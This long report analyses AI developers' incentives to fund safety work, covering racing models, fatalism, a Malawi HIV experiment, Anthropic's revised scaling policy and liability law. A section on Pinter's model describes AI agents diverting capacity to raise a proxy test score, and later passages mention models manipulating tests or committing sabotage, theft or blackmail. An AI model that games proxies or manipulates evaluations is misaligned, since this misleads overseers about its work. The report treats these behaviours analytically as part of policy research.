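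Competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference between racing and the common limit, and the neglected harm to rivals explains the rest, when Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two causes. This split assumes a starting risk of 75%, which is again the AI Futures Project's judgment. With a starting risk of 25%, competition explains only 44%. The results are therefore more informative about the relative strength of these policies than about the danger.

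Theorists disagree about whether a greater shared danger would slow the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the danger doesn't affect when players choose to act, because it cancels out of that decision. But Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which players don't race forever if the risk is high.

### Shared risk and misaligned AI agents

The risk of a shared loss can also weaken the market forces that limit misalignment in ordinary business. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a proxy score, such as a test result that the agent can improve without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. The agent divides its capacity between useful work and raising that score.

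Falling wages limit this diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer employees to work alongside them, so wages drop. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then becomes more profitable. Because profit is part of the agent's objective, the agent has less reason to divert more capacity.

But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the probability q of a loss that hits the whole economy and leaves only a fraction ρ of its income. The expected return on useful work then shrinks by the factor:

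1 − q + ρq

A developer applies this same discount when a rival might destroy part of what the developer has at stake. The common loss does not reduce the proxy score, so a higher q makes diversion relatively more attractive, and more diversion raises q further. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

Individual investors ignore their own effect on q and may therefore install too much AI capacity. If all firms spend more on checking their agents, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which offsets some of the benefit. Firms can do better if they coordinate to shift a little spending from new capacity to checking, because this reduces diversion without lowering useful production.

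Pinter's central parameter values give a single outcome with relatively little diversion. He got these values by asking advanced language models for plausible figures, so they are weak evidence about real agents. The model still shows why a firm's interest in profitable, obedient agents may protect less when the possible loss is shared.

### "Someone else will build it"

If a rival would release a similar dangerous system anyway, staying out may do little to protect the developer or anyone else. This matters when the developer decides whether to deploy. When it decides how much to spend on safety, the relevant question is whether its own care makes a difference, which it can even if someone else will build a dangerous system.

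A developer could be certain that a rival will release a similar system and still put the chance of the rival's system causing a catastrophe at 5%. Withdrawing would then change little, but the developer's safety work would keep 95% of its value. If the developer also builds a system, its own system would add to the danger, and safety work would reduce that added danger.

A developer may also justify staying in the race by saying that it is more careful than whoever would replace it. That argument works only if care makes a difference, so a developer that relies on it cannot consistently justify a small safety budget by saying that safety work is futile.

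The inference also fails if only the first system matters, as in the RAND model, where exactly one country develops AGI. A developer's care then has its full effect whenever that developer wins. In the worked example, a developer that expected to win one time in three would spend $0.29 billion on safety if it had to pay before knowing the result, but the full $1.39 billion if it could wait until it had won.

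It is doubtful that the winner takes everything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that solving alignment would not remove other dangers, such as misuse or a war to stop an adversary from obtaining AGI. Racing takes attention away from reducing all of these risks. Because they are competing risks, each lowers the value of a precaution against the others, but slowing down could reduce several at once.

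Rivals give a developer the best excuse for neglecting safety when their systems are likely to cause a final catastrophe soon and the developer can do nothing to make those systems safer. They can also justify avoiding slow safety work if the delay would let a more careless firm take the lead. They do not justify avoiding work that costs money but takes no extra time, such as monitoring a system already in use.

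## Is there evidence that such beliefs reduce precaution, among AI developers or anyone else?

In theory, people who think a precaution makes no difference will not take it. This is hard to test, because people who take few precautions may have other reasons for doing so. One of the clearest tests is a field experiment on HIV in Malawi, in which a researcher changed what people believed and then observed what they did.

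### A randomised experiment on HIV

People usually take more care when they think a risk is higher. *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (Kerwin, 2022) tested whether a very high perceived risk can have the opposite effect. Someone who believes that almost every unprotected sex act passes on HIV may conclude that they already have it, so avoiding further risk seems pointless.

Suppose that each act carries a risk x and that a person has already had n acts. One more act raises the chance of infection by:

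x × (1 − x)^n

For someone with four past acts, another adds 6.6 percentage points to the chance of infection if the risk per act, x, is 10%, 3.1 points if x is 50%, and less than a hundredth of a point if x is 90%. A higher risk per act therefore makes care look less useful once x passes a threshold, which Kerwin puts at 63% for one act and 22% for four. The factor (1 − x)^n is the chance that the person is still uninfected after n past acts, and it lowers the value of care just as a rival's risk did in the previous section. Kerwin describes the model as a version of the theory of competing risks, applied within a single disease.

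In 2012 he randomly selected 70 villages in the Zomba district of southern Malawi and assigned half of them to the treatment group. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 sexually active adults aged 18 to 49. At the end of the interview, people in the treatment villages heard that regular unprotected sex with an infected partner carries an average infection risk of about 10% a year. That is roughly one chance in a thousand per act, and the median person in the sample had overstated the per-act risk nearly a thousandfold.

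The interviewers found 1,292 of the participants again one to four months later. The information had lowered the perceived risk of infection from a single act with an infected partner by nearly 40 percentage points. The control group put that risk at 74% on average.

People who learn that a risk is lower than they thought should normally take more of it. Sexual activity rose by about 15% on average among the nine-tenths of participants with lower initial estimates of the risk, but fell by 49%, or about 0.8 acts a week, among the tenth with the highest estimates. The fall was larger for people who had been more sexually active before, as the theory predicts. People in the top tenth also became more likely to report having taken an HIV test. In an earlier draft, Kerwin (2018) estimated that a 1% increase in perceived risk reduced sexual activity by 2.3% among people with the lowest estimates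 and raised it by 2.9% among those with the highest. Kerwin (2025) published the final version in the *Economic Journal*.

The experiment relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour, and its main result depends on little more than a hundred people. Kerwin randomised the information but not the initial beliefs, and people in the top tenth were older and had been sexually active for longer. He controls for these differences, but others could still explain part of their response. When he separates beliefs about how common HIV is from beliefs about how easily it spreads, the beliefs about prevalence account for the pattern, although the information was about transmission.

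The change is also more abrupt than the theory implies. Behaviour reverses only at a perceived risk above 80%, perhaps because people imagine a cutoff beyond which infection is certain. If developers think the same way, one that puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% may still respond to bad news by taking more precautions, and only one almost sure of disaster may give up.

### Fatalism is not the usual response

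Fatalism is easily confused with the ordinary tendency to take less precaution when a danger seems smaller. In the Malawi experiment *Learning from Others' HIV Testing*, researchers randomly offered people incentives to learn their HIV results. As more people in a community learned their results, their neighbours concluded that AIDS caused fewer deaths than they had thought, and condom use fell significantly.

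*Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* reports another experiment in Malawi, with adults aged 45 and over. People there are often too pessimistic about their own survival, and the researchers gave some of the participants accurate information about mortality. A year later, those participants took fewer sexual risks and invested more in farming. This looks like a recovery from fatalism, but a main reason for the change in sexual behaviour was that they now expected people with HIV to live longer, which made potential partners riskier.

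Fatalism may affect other health decisions too. Kerwin cites a survey experiment by Akesson and colleagues in which people who came to see COVID-19 as more contagious became less willing to keep their distance. But stated willingness is weaker evidence than behaviour, and Akesson and colleagues did not find the difference the theory predicts between people with high and low initial beliefs.

All these experiments changed how dangerous something seemed. Kerwin's is relevant here because the change also made care seem more useful. To test perceived effectiveness (θ) more cleanly, researchers would tell people only how well a precaution works, without changing their estimate of the danger. In a study of floods, they would ask householders separately how likely they think a flood is and how much damage they think a barrier would prevent.

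### From households to AI companies

A person who catches HIV bears much of the harm, while an AI developer may bear only a small fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. Fatalism therefore has less room to reduce a company's safety spending. Kerwin could also tell villagers the measured risk of catching HIV, but developers have no equivalent figure for the effect of safety work.

Companies can also correct their beliefs in ways that individuals can't, by employing people who disagree, commissioning tests and comparing forecasts with results. But a few people may make the final decision. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders jointly own one share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary issue. Those four founders' beliefs about safety work may matter more than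 the average view of the staff.

A company may also find fatalism convenient, whereas a villager gains little from thinking that infection is inevitable. A company that says nobody can stop the race gives customers, investors and regulators a reason to let the race continue, whether or not its leaders believe the claim. Developers' public statements are therefore weaker evidence of what they believe than answers to a confidential survey.

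Kerwin warns that exaggerating a risk can backfire. The same could happen with AI, but his results suggest it would happen only among people who already think disaster is almost certain. Most participants took slightly more risk after hearing reassuring news, so telling developers that AI is safer than they think could easily make them less careful.

### What AI researchers and company leaders believe

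Surveys mostly measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) describes a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more emphasis on safety research.

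That second answer is hard to reconcile with widespread fatalism, because a researcher who thought safety work achieved nothing would have little reason to want more of it. But most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so they do not set AI companies' budgets. They could also want society to spend more and still think that a single company's spending makes no difference. To measure θ, a survey would have to ask respondents to estimate the risk with and without a particular safety programme.

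Alexander argues that company leaders are sincere when they warn of disaster, since many gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. If so, they believe that the risk is high, but this does not mean they think safety work is useless. One recent example suggests they think it can help. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to deliberately slow the development of AI capabilities. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, describe the purpose as letting safety and alignment research catch up. Slowing down for that reason makes sense only if the research is likely to help.

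Anthropic mentions existential risk in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It promises to try to reduce that risk but adds that there is "no assurance that our efforts will be successful" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Lawyers write such sentences to protect companies from lawsuits by investors, so a company could include the same one even if it thought its safety work removed nine-tenths of the risk.

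Two people close to the industry make stronger claims, though neither sets the safety budget of a leading AI laboratory. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, told Mills (2026) that he doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely. He wants companies to stop putting their computing power into better models. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that "human willpower" can work out how to scale the models safely.

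The most common form of fatalism in public debate concerns rivals. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) sums up the leading companies' shared motive as "If I don't build it, someone else will," though this is a critic's paraphrase and not a developer's own words. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) rejects inevitability and argues that unless the US Congress acts on AI, individual states have a political opening, and a moral duty, to protect their citizens. If governments can restrain every developer at once, a developer who correctly believes it can't stop the race alone may still be wrong to think that nobody can.

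### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic has explained in unusual detail how its beliefs about rivals changed one of the safety commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, no longer includes the commitment to pause.

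Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which might make the world less safe. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for, so it weakened the commitment because of a forecast about its rivals.

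Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in a post announcing the policy:

- The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. This made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had become hostile to regulation.
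- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report which describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The last reason comes closest to a belief that safety work fails, but RAND's example concerns the theft of models by foreign states, not misalignment. RAND also expects protection against such theft to need help from national security agencies, so part of the obstacle is securing their cooperation.

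Anthropic is more confident about misalignment itself. The policy covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. For these, the company expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry, whatever its rivals do, but it gives no guarantee because future models may detect and manipulate tests. It makes a weaker promise for systems that can automate or greatly speed up AI research. It plans to record and analyse all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish the results, but says it cannot ensure on its own that such systems are safe.

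A company with a θ of zero would have no reason to plan any of this. Anthropic also promises to follow some of its industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, like the airline in the previous section that will screen baggage as long as the other airline does. Such a promise makes sense for a company that believes its methods work but doubts that its rivals will take the same precautions.

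There are two reasons to question the argument about rivals. First, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original policy, and that the principles behind these standards helped inform early AI laws. Having already influenced its rivals, Anthropic cannot treat their behaviour as fixed. Second, commercial pressure would have favoured the same change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). He may well be right, but Anthropic would also have lost customers by stopping.

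Critics object mainly to the loss of firm limits. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the old policy with modestly strengthening safeguards and encouraging other companies to write frameworks. But he says Anthropic is now "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on its own judgment that a model's benefits exceed its risks.

The change could also reduce safety spending, even at a company that believes in safety work. Under the old promise, Anthropic had to finish its safeguards before releasing a more capable model, so any delay in safety work also delayed revenue. Anthropic says this requirement spurred it to make faster progress. The new policy replaces some requirements with public goals that the company grades itself on. Missing a goal may damage its reputation but need not delay a product. A belief about rivals can therefore weaken the commercial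 reason to fund safety work.

### Pauses and departures since the change

Anthropic continued to delay some work after it dropped the promise. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in its October prospectus that it had held back training a powerful new model over security concerns. Revenue was growing at the time, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so delay was probably expensive. A complete fatalist would not have accepted that expense to make the world safer. But a company may also want better security to stop competitors from stealing its work, so the delay is only moderate evidence that Anthropic believes safety measures work.

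Mowshowitz reads the prospectus less favourably in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluding that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety, perhaps because it was addressing investors. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic accepts short delays but not a lasting disadvantage.

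OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said his company is open to slowing down, according to Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?*. But the newspaper points out that no company wants to slow down alone.

The same article describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He left Anthropic and reportedly gave up shares he did not yet fully own. Coxon warned that companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without having worked out how to control it. Giving up the shares made his warning more credible than a statement that cost him nothing. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024.

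Departures like these make it harder to find fatalists in AI companies. A researcher who thinks nobody can make the systems safe has a strong reason to leave, while a more optimistic colleague has a reason to stay. If enough pessimists leave, a survey of current staff will find few fatalists, and the remaining staff may underestimate the danger. A low safety budget could then result from the optimism of those who stayed.

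But not everyone who leaves is a fatalist. Someone might resign because the company refuses to pay for safety work that they think could succeed. Coxon's complaint that companies have not solved control doesn't show whether he thinks they could. Not all worried researchers have left, either. Kokotajlo told Mills that companies still invite him to speak, and that they have a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether to stop.

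### What companies spend on safety

No leading AI developer seems to publish a complete account of what it spends on safety. The Indian Express reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, but that figure combines any computing used for safety tests with computing for training models and serving customers. The 5% safety share in one of Gan's scenarios, described earlier, is a starting assumption, so it can't substitute for data on actual spending.

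Even a company that wanted to publish a figure for its safety work would have to decide what to count. Staff who monitor models for dangerous behaviour clearly work on safety. It is harder to classify a security engineer who protects both a dangerous model and a trade secret, or a researcher whose training method makes a model more honest and more popular.

Publications give a rough picture of how companies divided their safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024, on research that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely.

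| Area of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Understanding how models work internally | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour in unusual situations | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
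| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

Research on human feedback made up 39% of the papers. Developers have a commercial reason to fund this work because they use it to prevent offensive answers and make chatbots more helpful. Excluding it reduces the total from 80 papers to 49. The three companies published nothing in the period on controlling a system that may already be misaligned, although such work would be useful to anyone who doubts that training can produce safe aims.

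A fatalist company would produce this pattern, since it would fund only the safety work that also improves its products, but a company with accurate beliefs that bears little of the harm would favour the same research. Delaney and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to reputation, regulation and usefulness, without referring to beliefs about catastrophe. They expected research on deliberately misaligned models, interacting systems and safety by design to progress slowly without outside support.

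A count of papers is also a poor measure of spending. One paper may take a few weeks of work and another a year of expensive experiments. Companies withhold some research to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers, and monitoring a model in use may never lead to a paper. The count also ended in July 2024, so it can't show what companies do now. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, includes plans to monitor the company's internal use of AI for signs of sabotage.

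### Telling the explanations apart

A low safety budget has several possible explanations, including strong commercial pressure. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and leading developers will have to earn a return on their share of that spending.

In the worked example, an accurate developer that bears 5% of the harm spends $1.39 billion on safety. The table shows four developers that each spend half as much, $0.69 billion, for different reasons. It also shows what would change each one's mind. (These figures are again illustrative arithmetic.)

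| Why the developer spends only $0.69bn | What would raise its spending | New spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks safety work is half as effective as it is | Proof that the work is twice as effective as it thought | 1.39 |
| It thinks the danger is half as large as it is | Proof of the true danger | 1.39 |
| It puts the chance that rivals cause a final catastrophe at 50% | A rule that cuts the chance to 5% | 1.34 |
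| It bears 2.5% of the harm | A share of 5% | 1.39 |

As with Birch and Cedar, outsiders can't tell these four developers apart from their budgets alone, but they could by seeing how each budget responds to the right news. Proof that a safety method works would raise only the budget of the developer that doubted it, because the other three already trust the method. Doubling the share of the harm that each developer bears wouldn't help distinguish them, because all four would raise their spending by the same $0.69 billion.

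Independent evaluators could run such a test alongside a trial of a new safety method. Before the trial, they would ask each developer in confidence how likely a catastrophe is, how much the method would reduce that chance, and what its rivals will do. After publishing the results, they would track how much staff time and computing power each developer gave to safety work that customers never notice. If budgets rose mainly at companies that had underestimated the method, while their other estimates stayed the same, that would be good evidence that doubt about safety work had lowered their spending. If budgets rose only after a serious accident, optimism about the risk would be a more likely reason for the earlier low spending, and if they rose only after a rule bound every company, competition would be the more likely reason.

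There are too few leading developers for reliable statistics, and real events rarely change only one belief. A serious accident can reveal a danger, discredit a safety method and prompt new rules all at once. Researchers could get closer to Kerwin's design by working with managers at many smaller AI companies. They would show a randomly chosen half of the managers evidence about a safety method, then ask every manager to divide a real research budget.

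Such an experiment would still miss people who have already left their companies, but researchers could ask them for the same two estimates of risk, with and without more safety work. Someone who left because they believed nothing could help would give two similar estimates, while someone who left because they thought the company was not trying hard enough would give a much lower estimate with more safety work.

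## Can liability alone correct the shortfall?

Developers have a reason to neglect safety when other people bear the harm. Liability removes that reason if it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause and they can afford to. But it does not change what a developer thinks its safety work achieves. How much that belief still lowers spending depends on the kind of liability.

### Strict liability and a developer that distrusts care

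Strict liability rewards safety work only through the harm that the developer expects it to prevent, so even enormous damages may not move a fatalist. The table returns to the worked example and supposes that the developer must pay for the whole $1,000 billion of harm and is able to. (The figures are again illustrative arithmetic.)

| Perceived effectiveness (θ) | Safety spending under full liability ($bn) | True risk | Damages that would produce the best budget ($bn) |
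|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.38 | 2.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | No amount is enough |

Full liability greatly increases safety spending by the developer with a θ of 0.1, which would spend nothing if it bore only 5% of the harm. It has no effect on spending by the developer with a θ of 0.01.

In principle, a court could offset a developer's doubt by multiplying the damages by 1/θ, as in the last column. But the court would have to know each developer's θ, and the larger damages would also distort the deployment decision. The developer with a θ of 0.1 would spend the right amount, $4.38 billion, but would still believe that a 9.2% risk remained. It would expect to pay $921 billion in damages, so it would release only systems worth more than $925 billion to it, even though society gains from any system worth more than $25.4 billion.

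Even without a multiplier, strict liability works like a tax on deployment. Full liability would keep a complete fatalist from releasing the $80 billion system in the earlier example. Society would avoid the $20 billion loss from a careless release but forgo the $54.6 billion gain from a careful one. Not releasing the system is the best outcome only if the fatalist is right that safety work cannot prevent misalignment.

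*Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2024) studies this kind of disagreement, between an injurer and a victim who hold different beliefs about how likely harm is after a given precaution. It calls an injurer "precaution-pessimistic" if the injurer always thinks precautions reduce the risk by less than the victim thinks. The injurer's beliefs determine how much care it takes under strict liability, but a negligence rule can base the required care on the victim's beliefs.

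Higher damages encourage care in this model, but they also shift the loss from the victim to the injurer. If the injurer thinks harm is more likely than the victim does, the injurer expects to lose more from paying damages than the victim expects to gain from receiving them. Franzoni concludes that negligence is the best rule when the injurer always considers harm more likely than the victim does, and that strict liability with damages greater than the harm is best when the injurer always considers it less likely.

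This result favours negligence for the developer in the example, which is right about the risk when there is no safety spending but overestimates it at every higher budget. For an optimist like Cedar, it favours the other rule, and a court could not tell from a developer's accounts which rule would work better. Franzoni also assumes that both sides' beliefs are reasonable given the evidence. If the developer is simply wrong, there is even less reason to let its belief determine how much care it takes.

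### Negligence rewards care directly

A negligence rule gives a developer a reason to take care whether or not it believes safety work can prevent misalignment, because a developer that meets the standard of care is not liable for damages. Similarly, a driver who thinks a speed limit is pointless still slows down near a police car.

Courts can set the standard by Judge Learned Hand's rule, from an American case of 1947, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability and gravity of the injury. In the example, the right standard is $4.38 billion. A complete fatalist that ignored it would expect a 10% chance of having to pay damages, so it will comply if:

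4.38 < 0.10 × damages it would have to pay

The developer complies once the damages exceed about $44 billion, less than a twentieth of the harm. Under strict liability, even damages for the full $1,000 billion would not make it spend anything on safety.

Under negligence, a fatalist's safety spending depends heavily on how high it thinks the risk is, which made no difference before. A fatalist that puts the risk at 95% would comply with the standard if it stood to lose only $4.6 billion, while one that puts it at 1% would have to stand to lose $438 billion. Negligence can therefore lead fatalists who think the risk is high to spend on safety, but it has little effect on optimists. A developer that put the risk at 0.1% would ignore the standard even if it had to pay for the whole harm.

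*A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity* (Teitelbaum 2007) compares the two rules under ambiguity, when people do not know the relevant probabilities. It finds that neither rule generally produces the best level of care, but that negligence is more robust to ambiguity and may therefore be superior. The pessimistic injurer in the model generally takes more care as ambiguity grows, whereas a fatalist takes less, so the model supports negligence but does not describe the fatalistic developer.

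Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, let the victim take precautions too. They also find that negligence is likely to do better than strict liability, and propose combining it with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. In Mondello (2013), *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, injurers are unsure how costly a major accident would be. Mondello finds instead that if the court and the regulator agree, both rules lead to the same level of care, which is never the best one. This result is less relevant here because a fatalist doubts the effect of care, not the size of the harm.

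Under negligence, unlike strict liability, victims bear the remaining 2.1% risk once the developer has met the standard. That risk amounts to $21 billion of expected harm. If the developer would lose nothing else in a catastrophe, it will release any system worth more than $4.38 billion to it. It would therefore release a system worth $15 billion, even though doing so would leave society $10.4 billion worse off.

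Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, makes a similar objection. He argues that under negligence law, courts can judge the precautions taken in an activity but not the decision to engage in it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that courts do treat a release as negligent in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That precedent fits a system that nobody should release, but it is a weaker guide to one that helps millions of people and carries a 2% risk of disaster.

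### "Nothing would have prevented it"

A developer accused of negligence might use its belief that misalignment cannot be prevented as a defence. It could argue that it did not breach its duty because no reasonable precaution existed. It could also admit that it was careless but argue that more care would not have prevented the harm.

Weil thinks the first defence could succeed, because a court cannot blame a developer for omitting a precaution that nobody knows how to take. Ramakrishnan thinks it would backfire, because a developer that released a dangerous system while believing it could not reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, which courts award for reckless indifference as well as malice. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's misaligned behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions.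 OpenAI, for instance, has cited its safety testing in defending a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

These cases concern harm to individual users, so they may not predict how a developer would argue after a catastrophe. Still, fatalism is risky for a company that keeps releasing new systems, because plaintiffs could use it as evidence if its staff wrote in an internal memo that "nothing we do will make this safe".

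The second defence is harder to answer. A claimant in a negligence case must normally show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its product, caused the harm. If a developer skipped a round of safety tests, the claimant must show that those tests would have led it to cancel the release or add a safeguard that worked. Weil argues that this will be hard to prove because AI models are opaque, which he sees as another reason to prefer strict liability.

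In the worked example, a developer that spent nothing created a 10% risk, and proper care would have left a risk of 2.1%. If a catastrophe happens, the chance that proper care would have prevented it is therefore 79%. That satisfies the usual civil test, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. But if the court thinks safety work is only half as effective as it really is, it will put the chance at about 40% and the claim will fail. The developer can defeat the claim by proving only that safety work is less than about 63% as effective as the claimant says.

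A literal version of the test would also weaken the standard when the court is perfectly informed. A developer that spent $1.29 billion would leave a risk of 4.2%, twice the risk under proper care. If it spent any more, no victim could show that proper care would probably have prevented the catastrophe, so it could spend less than a third of what the standard requires and never pay damages.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the test when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In failure-to-warn cases, they may presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), ruling that a court may infer that an act caused an accident if the act was wrongful because it raised the chance of that kind of accident. Under that rule, the developer that spent $1.29 billion could still lose.

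He also suggests allowing juries to infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, such as theft or blackmail. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful, so it would still have a reason to meet the standard. These doctrines make the causation defence much less dangerous, but they leave much to each judge's discretion, and a developer that expects a sympathetic court may take less care than the law requires.

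### Damages that nobody can collect

Every calculation so far depends on what the developer can pay. Shavell named this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Ramakrishnan points out that the worst harms from AI could bankrupt even the richest developer, and argues that strict liability gives the developer particularly weak incentives in that case.

He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose one of three safety programmes:

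| Programme | Cost ($m) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. Moving from the basic to the advanced programme would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million on average, so it stays with the basic one.

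Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give this developer a significant incentive to choose the better programmes. His figures support this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. If courts require the advanced programme, the developer will buy it for $50 million, because the basic one would cost $60 million including expected damages. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer is better off buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy, at a cost of $60 million rather than $200 million. A standard that is too expensive relative to the developer's assets can therefore produce less care than a lower one.

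In the main example, the two rules lead to these budgets:

| Most the developer can pay ($bn) | Fatalist, strict liability ($bn) | Fatalist, negligence ($bn) | Accurate view, strict liability ($bn) | Accurate view, negligence ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0 | 4.38 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.38 | 2.08 | 4.38 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.38 |

The table assumes that damages are the developer's only loss and that the causation defence fails. The fatalist is easier to hold to the standard than the developer with an accurate view. The fatalist complies once it can pay $44 billion, but the accurate developer complies only once it can pay about $78 billion. The accurate developer knows that a modest budget removes most of the risk, so it may prefer to spend less than the standard and risk a lawsuit. The fatalist sees no benefit in a modest budget, so it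 either meets the standard or spends nothing.

A fatalist developer that expects half of all catastrophes to leave no working courts will meet the standard only if it could lose about $88 billion in the other half.

A large liability claim can even make a developer more dangerous. Ramakrishnan warns that a firm awaiting a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by racing to build something profitable enough to save it. If the firm is likely to go bankrupt anyway, it has little more to lose from a second disaster.

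### Charging for near misses

To deal with damages that nobody can collect, Weil would charge developers for the risk of catastrophe earlier, when they can still pay. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, he proposes punitive damages after a near miss, a limited accident that could easily have been a disaster. The court would add an amount for the larger harm that the developer risked but did not cause.

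Suppose a developer can expect ten near misses for every catastrophe, and safety work prevents both equally well. Punitive damages of $100 billion for each near miss would then give the developer the same incentive as damages of $1 trillion for a catastrophe. That is still an enormous penalty, but the amount needed would be smaller if near misses were more common.

Near-miss damages could also lead developers to spend more on safety even if they believe misalignment cannot be prevented. A developer may think that nobody can control a superintelligent system and still accept that it can stop its present models from breaking into other companies' computers. If the developer thinks safety work is half as effective against near misses as it really is, it would spend $3.69 billion in this example, even if it thought the same work did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

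The proposal relies on near misses and catastrophes having the same causes. If they don't, developers will become very good at preventing small accidents without getting any better at preventing large ones. Courts would also have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that never happened. A developer that faces $100 billion in damages for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it.

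### Insurers and rivals as supervisors

A government could also require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Insurance normally creates moral hazard, which means people take less care because somebody else will pay. But insurers can offset this by inspecting their customers, charging careful ones less and refusing to cover reckless ones. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research.

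Insurance is especially useful for correcting a fatalist's spending because the premium depends on what the insurer believes. Suppose an insurer with an accurate view of the risk could cover the whole $1,000 billion and charged exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $100 billion for a developer that spent nothing on safety and $21 billion for one that spent $4.38 billion. The fatalist would expect the safety work to prevent nothing, but it would still spend $4.38 billion to save $79 billion on its premium.

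No insurer is likely to offer that much cover. If the policy paid at most $50 billion, the discount would lead the fatalist to spend only $1.39 billion, the same as a developer with an accurate view that bore 5% of the harm. Insurance can therefore correct for the belief, but it makes the developer account for harm to others only up to the policy limit. The insurer must also be able to see how much real safety work the developer does and judge what it achieves. Without measurements of that effect, the insurer may know little more than the developer.

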